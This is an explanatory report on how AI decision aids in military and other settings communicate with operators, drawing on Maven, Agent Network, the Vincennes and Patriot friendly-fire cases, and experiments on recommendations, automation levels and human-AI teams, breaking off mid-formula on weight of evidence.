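# How AI decision aids should communicate with their operators: reasoning, recommendations and alerts without overload

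## What is an AI decision aid, and what does it ask of its operator?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person information, warnings or proposed actions but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems, and armed forces use them to sort surveillance data, compare plans and pick out possible targets. The operator is the person who uses the aid during the task, such as someone at a radar console or a member of a commander's staff. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, traces decision support back to the 1970s, when the software relied on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train much of it on data instead, and vendors advertise large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that draft briefings and reports for analysts.

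A decision aid differs from a system that acts by itself. In the definition Wood and colleagues use, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Some US Air Force fighters carry a collision avoidance system that also acts by itself. It takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, at which point the pilot has no time to read advice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of the research, reports that the system has saved several lives.

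The line between aiding a decision and making it is less clear than the definitions imply. Wood and colleagues argue that an aid that only sorts military intelligence leaves the most serious judgements to people, while one that nominates targets may let people offload those judgements to it even though they still formally make them.

A watch officer in a warship's operations room might have forty aircraft on her screen. Her AI decision aid labels each one as airliner, friendly, hostile or unknown, and recommends that she ignore it, call it on the radio, warn it off or prepare to fire, but she decides what to do. Suppose one aircraft is descending towards the ship and has not answered two radio calls. The aid labels it hostile and recommends that she prepare to fire.

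### Four functions, each with its own level

The officer's aid automates some parts of her job more than others, so a single level of automation can't describe it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can set each anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

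| Function | The officer does it | Officer and aid share it | The aid does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | She adjusts the radar and asks other ships for their data | The aid merges the feeds and she picks which to view | The aid selects the sensors and filters what reaches her screen |
| Analysing | She works out from speed, height and route what each aircraft is | The aid suggests a label and she confirms it | The aid labels every aircraft |
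| Choosing | She thinks of the possible responses herself | The aid lists responses, ranks them or proposes one | The aid settles on a response |
| Acting | She makes the radio call | The aid drafts the message and sends it when she approves | The aid sends it |

Software can be in the right-hand column for gathering and analysing and still be a decision aid, but not if it is also there for choosing. The middle column covers a wide range of aids. One that lists every response leaves most of the thinking to the officer, while one that proposes a single response and carries it out unless she objects within ten seconds leaves her a veto and very little time to use it.

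Parasuraman and colleagues built the model on the observation that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. They therefore judge a design first by its effects on the operator, such as mental workload and loss of skill, and then by factors such as reliability. Later experiments varied the levels of automation in simulated tasks, and the National Academies committee bases its advice on them. AI that helps people understand a situation, especially by combining large and mixed sets of data, is the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared. Help with choosing can be useful if the operator can easily see the basis for a recommendation, though it may also bias the decision. Automating a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it, carries the greatest risk when the system is wrong.

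The level of automation can also change during a task. In adaptive automation the system changes the level, for instance when the operator's performance drops, while in adaptable automation the operator changes it. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the committee cites, found that operator control generally brought better performance and lower workload, though it drew on a limited number of studies. But a busy officer may have no time to change the level.

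Some researchers reject the whole scheme, objecting that it has little scientific grounding, fixes the division of labour in advance and treats people and machines as interchangeable. The committee sides with Kaber and Endsley, two human-factors researchers who answer that the levels give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning and need not stay fixed. But Kaber himself seems to have some doubts. In a reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning endorse his suggestion that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where predictions and real-life observations differ. The four functions are more reliable for describing what an aid does than for predicting how its operator will cope.

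### Maven and Agent Network

The US military's flagship aid is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to find objects in surveillance video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account and relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven puts many streams of data on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around possible targets, and people check the labels. An operator can then select a target and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. An algorithm ranks these options. The operator can order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Language-model tools answer questions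 about documents and let users build their own assistants.

Maven automates the four functions to different degrees. It heavily automates gathering, does a first pass of analysis for people to validate, and ranks the options to choose from. A person must order any action, but the button for that order is in the same window as the recommendation.

Maven is spreading quickly. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a 1 October agreement opened it to every Marine command, and that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. The military's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). CSIS projects a total of roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's own claim about growth. Training has had to catch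 up, and the Army's standard course for soldiers who will operate Maven is to last eight hours (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, goes further in that it uses agents, software that works through a multi-step task once given a goal. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The release states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that it will recommend courses of action, or options for a military plan, and that people will keep "supervisory roles". The Pentagon's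 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the project, gives its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Newsroom America reports that the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

These announcements set out what the Pentagon intends, but not what a staff officer will see on the screen or how much of the scanning she will be able to inspect. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Maven's role in CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders, is also uncertain. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official calls a platform for sharing a picture of the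 battlefield and a platform for command "two fundamentally different things", and wonders which one Maven will become.

### What the officer has to do

The ship's watch officer needs situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies committee adopts, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. With the descending aircraft, the officer perceives its height, speed and silence, comprehends that it has left the normal airliner route, and projects that it will be within range of the ship in three minutes. An aid can help or fail at any level. For example, if it puts a correct label on the wrong aircraft, that is a failure of perception, and good planning afterwards can't repair it. The committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in military and other fields, in which situation awareness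 predicted performance.

The officer has to keep track of the aid as well as the sky. If a radar feed has dropped out, the label "hostile" may rest on old data, and she can discount it only if she knows about the dropout. Other people on the ship need information for their own roles too. The committee points out that a fact doesn't help if one team member has it but a different member needs it, and it recommends displays that fit each role so that nobody has to read everything.

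An operator's workload is the demand that her tasks place on her limited time and attention. If she is already tracking forty aircraft, using a radio and answering a captain's questions, a new panel of information adds to that workload because she has to read it, even if the information is helpful.

Trust is the officer's attitude towards the aid, while reliance is what she does with its output. The two often go together, but an officer who distrusts the aid may still follow it because she has thirty seconds to decide and no better option, and one who trusts it may still check its output because the stakes are high. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of which recommendations she accepted.

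An operator can rely on an aid too much or too little. If the descending aircraft is hostile, the officer is correct to accept the recommendation, and she under-relies if she rejects it. If it is an airliner with a broken radio, she over-relies if she accepts, and rejecting the advice would have been correct. Suppose the aid is right in 95 of 100 cases. An officer who accepts everything makes 95 right decisions and catches none of the five errors. A colleague rejects ten recommendations, four of them wrong and six of them right. If each rejection of good advice counts as a mistake, he makes only 93 right decisions, but he catches four of the five errors. Which officer a navy should prefer depends on how serious the errors are, and these scores count a wasted radio call the same as a missile fired at an airliner.

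### Why watching a good machine is hard

People are bad at monitoring an aid and stepping in when it goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, in "Ironies of Automation". As the National Academies committee summarises her argument, the more advanced the automation, the more the human contribution matters and the less likely the human is to have kept the skills for it. After a year of confirming the aid's labels, the watch officer has classified very few aircraft by hand, and the one she must classify herself will be ambiguous, with the captain standing beside her.

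Researchers call the wider difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who supervises automation loses track of the situation and performs poorly when she has to take over. The committee gives several causes. Operators become less vigilant and trust the system too much or too little, the system gives poor feedback about what it is doing, and people engage less with a task when they only watch it. Automation is also meant to free people for other work, so their attention goes there.

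Better automation can make this worse. An officer keeps checking an aid that mislabels one aircraft in five, but if it mislabels only one in five hundred, hundreds of checks that find no error teach her that checking is a waste of time. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) call the result the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance while all is well but causes more trouble when it fails. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is a similar idea, with the addition that reliability itself makes people less aware of critical information.

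Much of this evidence comes from simulations with older kinds of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably ask for research closer to real operating environments. However, the mechanism does not seem to depend on the technology. In the studies the committee reviewed, intermediate levels of automation improved awareness over full automation, but generally not by enough to remove the problem. The committee also notes that displaying more about the system helps only once the operator is looking at the display.

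### The price of checking

An operator needs information to judge an aid's advice, but reading it uses up time and attention that the aid was meant to save. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that before such systems, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The figures are rough and come from an interested party, but they show that most of the time to be saved is in collecting data. An analyst who verifies each detection against all the original sources spends that time collecting data again.

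Suppose the watch officer needs a minute to classify an aircraft by hand, five seconds to read the aid's label, and fifty seconds to check that label against the radar data. Classifying forty aircraft by hand takes her forty minutes. With the aid, it takes almost thirty-seven minutes if she checks every label, and ten if she checks one in five and accepts the other thirty-two unchecked. Nearly all the saving comes from the labels she doesn't check. It therefore matters a great deal whether she checks the right eight, and whether a better display could cut each check from fifty seconds to fifteen without hiding information she needs.

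CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It supports the claim about speed with several figures, including an exercise series in which about twenty people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than two thousand. But it gives no measurement of judgement quality, which is harder to achieve because each person in such a small team has far more to judge.

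*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data, so each officer holds a slice and passes judgements upward. The paper wants AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. It also warns that too small a staff loses the redundancy that keeps a headquarters working when its network is severed or a section chief is lost. Commanders have always relied on summaries, but an AI aid changes how many people have handled the material before the commander sees it.

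### Teammate or tool?

Designers disagree about what an AI decision aid should be. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate, because the word leads users to expect more than designers can deliver and may leave them "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and that people stay in control.

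The National Academies committee grants that the objection has merit but keeps the teammate metaphor, mainly because people and AI systems can depend on each other. A soldier depends on a map, but the map does not adjust to the soldier, whereas an AI system may do part of a shared task and need to coordinate with the people doing the rest. The committee also argues that team members need not be human, since armed forces already work with dogs and other animals, and that they need not have equal authority. It accepted in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of what a good teammate must do, but saw that standard as a goal to build towards. Whether or not the AI is called a teammate, the committee expects a person with AI to outperform either alone only if the person can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input and control it in time.

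The two sides agree that a human should be in charge, so they differ mainly over how much the aid should do unprompted. A designer who sees the aid as a teammate will build two-way communication about goals and reasons, let the aid track the officer's workload as well as its own limits, and have it point out what she may have missed. A designer who sees it as a tool will favour predictable behaviour, visible controls and output that arrives when she asks for it, in language that does not suggest a colleague. Agent Network scans continuously, which puts it closer to the teammate design, although the Pentagon describes the people around it as supervisors. Both designs have drawbacks that the watch officer would notice. An aid designed as a tool may not alert her to the descending aircraft because she never selected it, while one designed as a teammate may interrupt a radio call to do so.

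## What has gone wrong between operators and decision aids in military operations?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Several of the ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The aircraft was an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and the ship's radar had tracked the climb correctly throughout.

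The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines sensor data, tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Aegis automated most of the data gathering, but people still had to identify each aircraft and decide how to respond. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between take-off and impact from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

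### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. When one of its guns jammed, the ship turned so hard to bring another to bear that books and equipment fell off the desks. Captain Will Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on his air warfare officer for information about aircraft. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian flights shared with the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14s there. The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule and answered none of the ship's radio warnings.

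The crew's first error was to misidentify Flight 655. An aircraft's transponder answers a ship's electronic query with a code, and Flight 655 sent an ordinary civilian code for the whole flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw, on a separate panel, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced it, and another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large shared screens. The investigators traced the error to the way the panel worked. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the panel kept receiving signals from the area where he had first pointed it. As the airliner's symbol moved out to sea, the panel could still pick up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a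 commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information to the senior officers by headset, began to report that it was descending. He later said he had spoken up at every gap on the circuit because he feared the officers were forgetting about the aircraft.

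| Point in the engagement | Aegis record | What one crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles from the ship | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Shortly before launch | 12,000 feet and climbing, speed 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, speed 445 knots |
| First missile launched, 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Impact, 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The right-hand column needs some caution because investigators only began interviewing the crew three days later. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit, and some of the crew may have remembered that figure and placed it earlier. Misremembering can't explain the spoken reports, however, because several people heard them before the captain fired.

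The reason the coordinator made those reports is still uncertain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The investigators also thought he might have misread his console, or read out only the distance, which his listeners took for altitude. The two would have been easy to confuse because, between 15 and 10 miles out, the distance in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both between 10 and 15, and only the distance was falling.

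The correct altitude was on a small numerical read-out at the operators' consoles, including the air warfare officer's. He passed on the spoken reports without checking the read-out, and later said of the men who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." The shared screens that he and the captain used could show an aircraft's position, speed and label, but not its live altitude. Everyone could therefore see the mistaken label "F-14", but someone had to look at a console read-out to see the altitude, which would have cast doubt on the attack. The shared screen also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, and the captain counted the aircraft's position, three or four miles off centre, against it.

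The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and heading for the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Nobody can check exactly what the captain and his senior advisers saw, because the tapes could not show what was on their own consoles.

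The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft to be no threat, and two of the crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. The comparison is only partial, because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides and the ship was not in a gun battle.

The error persisted after the engagement. The crew of the Vincennes reported that evening that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that Crowe first told the public much the same.

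### The Navy's answer: TADMUS

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the shared screens and making the identification panel follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to the Vincennes shootdown and to Iraq's mistaken attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987. After the Stark, the US military reminded its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. A better display therefore had to help a crew recognise a real attack as well as an airliner.

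*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the two people who decide how to respond. Earlier simulator tests had shown experienced officers making some of the same errors as the Vincennes crew, so it is hard to blame the shootdown on one unusually poor crew. The officers in the tests confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and stuck to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned afterwards.

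The designers chose to draw the data already in the ship's systems, without filtering it or processing it heavily, so that officers didn't have to remember it. A side-view plot showed an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, and the range of its weapons and the ship's. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. A timeline showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already carried out.

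Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. The scenarios were coastal peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. Morrison and colleagues paused the teams at set points to ask which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. They did no better by the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other for basic sensor data. The prototype made no difference to how many aircraft they warned or illuminated with fire-control radar.

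Officers liked the displays they could take in at a glance, and rated the mostly textual ones, especially a list of alerts, as harder to use. They rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They also thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but none of the measures counted aircraft wrongly shot down, so this remains their opinion. Although the programme began after a ship fired when it should have held back, its clearest finding about action was that crews defended themselves more promptly.

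The experiment was also limited because the teams used an earlier prototype than the one the paper describes, without a built-in map, and because the researchers could not test the panels separately. The results support organising the data around the decisions that officers have to make, but it is unclear whether the plot, the evidence panel or something else produced them.

### Patriot in Iraq

The Vincennes crew passed on the wrong altitude although Aegis had the right data, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the software itself was wrong. American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In a third incident, the crew of an American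 aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and one as a probable success. The system's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense when dozens of missiles arrive at once, but the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for each missile Patriot engaged.

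With a ratio like that, an operator can't simply trust even very accurate software. If it recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will report about thirteen missiles, four of which are friendly aircraft with pilots aboard. An operator who has trained only against missile attacks has little reason to expect nearly a third of those reports to be wrong.

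The systems that should have caught such errors were also weak. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also shared too little information with other radars and command posts, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board wanted operators to have more control, with new displays, software and training to support it. The full report is classified, and its public summary does not describe what the crews saw in the seconds before they fired. According to the summary, the investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

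CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, also describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. In *Patriot Wars*, which CNAS published, John Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with decades of experience of Patriot, attributes much of the problem to poor preparation. The Army had automated a demanding job without working out what supervising the automation would require, and its crews practised routine drills instead of developing the expertise to recognise when the software was wrong. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem in which operators have very little time to recover. Telling crews to trust the system less would not have given them a better way to identify aircraft.

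### Gaza and the twenty-second review

The dispute over Israel's use of AI in Gaza is about how carefully people check what an aid proposes. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who described a system of that name that marked people as suspected militants. Some said officers often spent only about twenty seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

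The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, does describe Lavender as an AI-assisted targeting system that helps generate recommendations, but it mentions Lavender only in passing and does not address how long the reviews took.

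The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who rush it. However, the officers were anonymous, and the military has an obvious interest in denying what they said. The twenty-second figure therefore remains a serious allegation, which outsiders could verify only with records of how long analysts spent on each target and what they opened in that time.

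### Iran, 2026

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, has also raised concern about speed. Brennan reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, combined the intelligence and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Faster communication also protected people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from twenty or thirty minutes.

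A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the war has become part of the argument over AI targeting. The US military's use of Maven in the campaign is well documented, but AI's role in this strike is not established, including whether Maven or any other AI system proposed the school as a target. An investigation would have to trace where the target came from, how old the information about the building was, whether the screen showed its age, and what the people who approved the strike had checked. If the information was out of date, an officer could have followed every step of the review and still approved a strike on a school, with or without AI.

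Witnesses before Congress argued on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Vincennes is a precedent for their concern, because her captain made the decision himself, and a superior officer had agreed to it after hearing the same mistaken identification.

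### What better communication could have prevented

Only the Vincennes and Patriot cases have enough established facts for a detailed comparison.

| Type of failure | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Radar data correct; crew attached a stray military code to the airliner | Software classified aircraft as missiles; friendly identification performed poorly |
| Display | No live altitude on the shared screens | Poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft |
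| Trust | Officers accepted colleagues' spoken reports | The Army trained operators to trust the software |
| Time | Under four minutes from the captain's first warning to his decision | No public timeline in the board's summary |
| Procedure | Nobody confirmed the report of a descent before it reached the captain | Largely automatic operation, with weak links to other units |

The row on trust shows why general advice about trusting machines is of little use. The Vincennes officers would have done better to believe their system over their colleagues, but the Patriot crews trusted their system too much. Both groups needed a quick way to compare a conclusion with the evidence for it.

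The altitude error was the easiest to prevent. An arrow on the shared screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have shown everyone that the spoken reports were wrong, without a new sensor or artificial intelligence. The identification error would have been a little harder to prevent. If the panel had displayed where the military code came from, the sailor could have seen that it belonged to something near the runway rather than to the aircraft he had selected. Crowe may still be right that the captain would have fired at an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching, but the captain would not have had these two false reasons for firing.

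Better communication would have helped the Patriot crews less. A display could have warned them that the label "missile" was based only on the battery's own radar and that almost everything else in the sky was friendly, but it could not have fixed the identification system or supplied a second radar's view, because the necessary link did not exist. The board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would have protected pilots even if a crew misread its screen.

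If the officers' account of Gaza is accurate, the main failure there was procedural. An aid could have listed the evidence against a target and the age of each source, but a reviewer with twenty seconds and one thing to check would not have read the list.

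## Should the aid recommend an answer or help the operator reach one?

A decision aid can propose one answer, rank several, or wait for the operator to raise a possibility and then show her the evidence for and against it. The watch officer would see something different about the descending aircraft in each case.

| Design | On the officer's screen | What she has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
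| One recommendation | "Prepare to fire" | Accept or reject it | She accepts it without looking for contrary evidence |
| Ranked list | Warn again; aim the fire-control radar; prepare to fire | Compare the options | She takes the top one out of habit, or the best response isn't listed |
| Evidence on request | For "airliner": civilian code, took off from a shared airfield. Against: descending, silent | Think of the possibilities and weigh the evidence | She never thinks of the right possibility, or runs out of time |

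All three leave the decision with her. They differ most in what happens when the aid is wrong.

### When the aid is wrong

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who gets the wrong instruction can make things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended an action. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless designers can assume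 a perfectly reliable aid.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. One version of the aid only listed the relevant information, while others recommended pairings, either by ranking all of them or by giving fewer options, down to a single best choice. Correct output made decisions faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended pairings than when it only gave information, and ranking the options did not remove the problem. A less reliable aid reduced accuracy whether it gave recommendations or only information.

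Both experiments were small. They do not show that information is safe, since a wrong description of the ice also misled pilots, or that recommendations are always worse, since a recommendation may help more when it is right. Suppose that when the aid is right, the watch officer decides correctly 97 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 90 per cent with information alone. When the aid is wrong, the figures are 40 and 70 per cent. The recommendation gains 7 percentage points when the aid is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, so it produces more correct decisions only if the aid is right more than 30/37 of the time, or about 81 per cent. If a mistake made when the aid is wrong does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the threshold rises to about 98 per cent.

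Whether the aid should recommend an answer depends on how reliable it is in the kind of case the operator is facing. An aid that is right about 99 aircraft in 100 may do far worse on airliners with broken radios, and the operator will probably know less about those cases too.

### More automation and harder failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for a pattern across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a function or took on a later function, such as choosing what to do. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other to +1 when they match.

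More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action (+0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, and so cope better when the aid stops working.

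The −0.90 is the most quoted reason for giving operators information instead of recommendations, but the evidence behind it is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and some of the researchers who wrote the meta-analysis also worked on both. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The failure was also a complete breakdown, which an operator can hardly miss, whereas a bad recommendation looks just like a good one. This makes the icing experiment closer to the watch officer's problem, although it is much smaller.

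Expert operators may also behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professionals in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Defenders of the effect replied that the simulation and its measures could not support such a strong conclusion. The direction of the effect remains plausible, but its size in a real operations room is unknown.

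### Do people and AI do better together?

An armed force that gives its officers a decision aid presumably expects officer and aid together to do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that expectation with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

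People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options.

The result also depended on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss compared with the AI alone (−0.54). One team in the sample ran the same design on different tasks:

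| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. If that is right, an operator who is bad at a task has the most reason to want the aid's help but is least able to make up for its weaknesses.

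In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks the AI had already made a complete decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might work better to give the AI only the parts of a task that it does best. Only three of the experiments tried a fixed division of this kind, and their average gain (0.22) was not statistically significant.

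*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later synthesis of research on generative AI, found much the same. Its AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI divided the work, but this analysis was exploratory and can't establish that the division was the cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs.

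Neither synthesis shows that a navy should remove the officer, because results varied enormously between experiments and the averages treat accuracy, speed and quality as one kind of score. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, so the comparison with unaided people matters more. But the losses do show that having a person review a recommendation doesn't by itself produce a good check on it.

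### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that decision aids should help operators evaluate options instead of producing an answer and then justifying it. He calls this evaluative AI. The aid may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the operator chooses which one to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a rival. Miller wants people to rely on evidence rather than recommendations, and to control which possibilities they explore and when. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example that shows users what in a picture of a skin lesion counts for and against each diagnosis.

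That tool uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the weight is

log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not-h) ]

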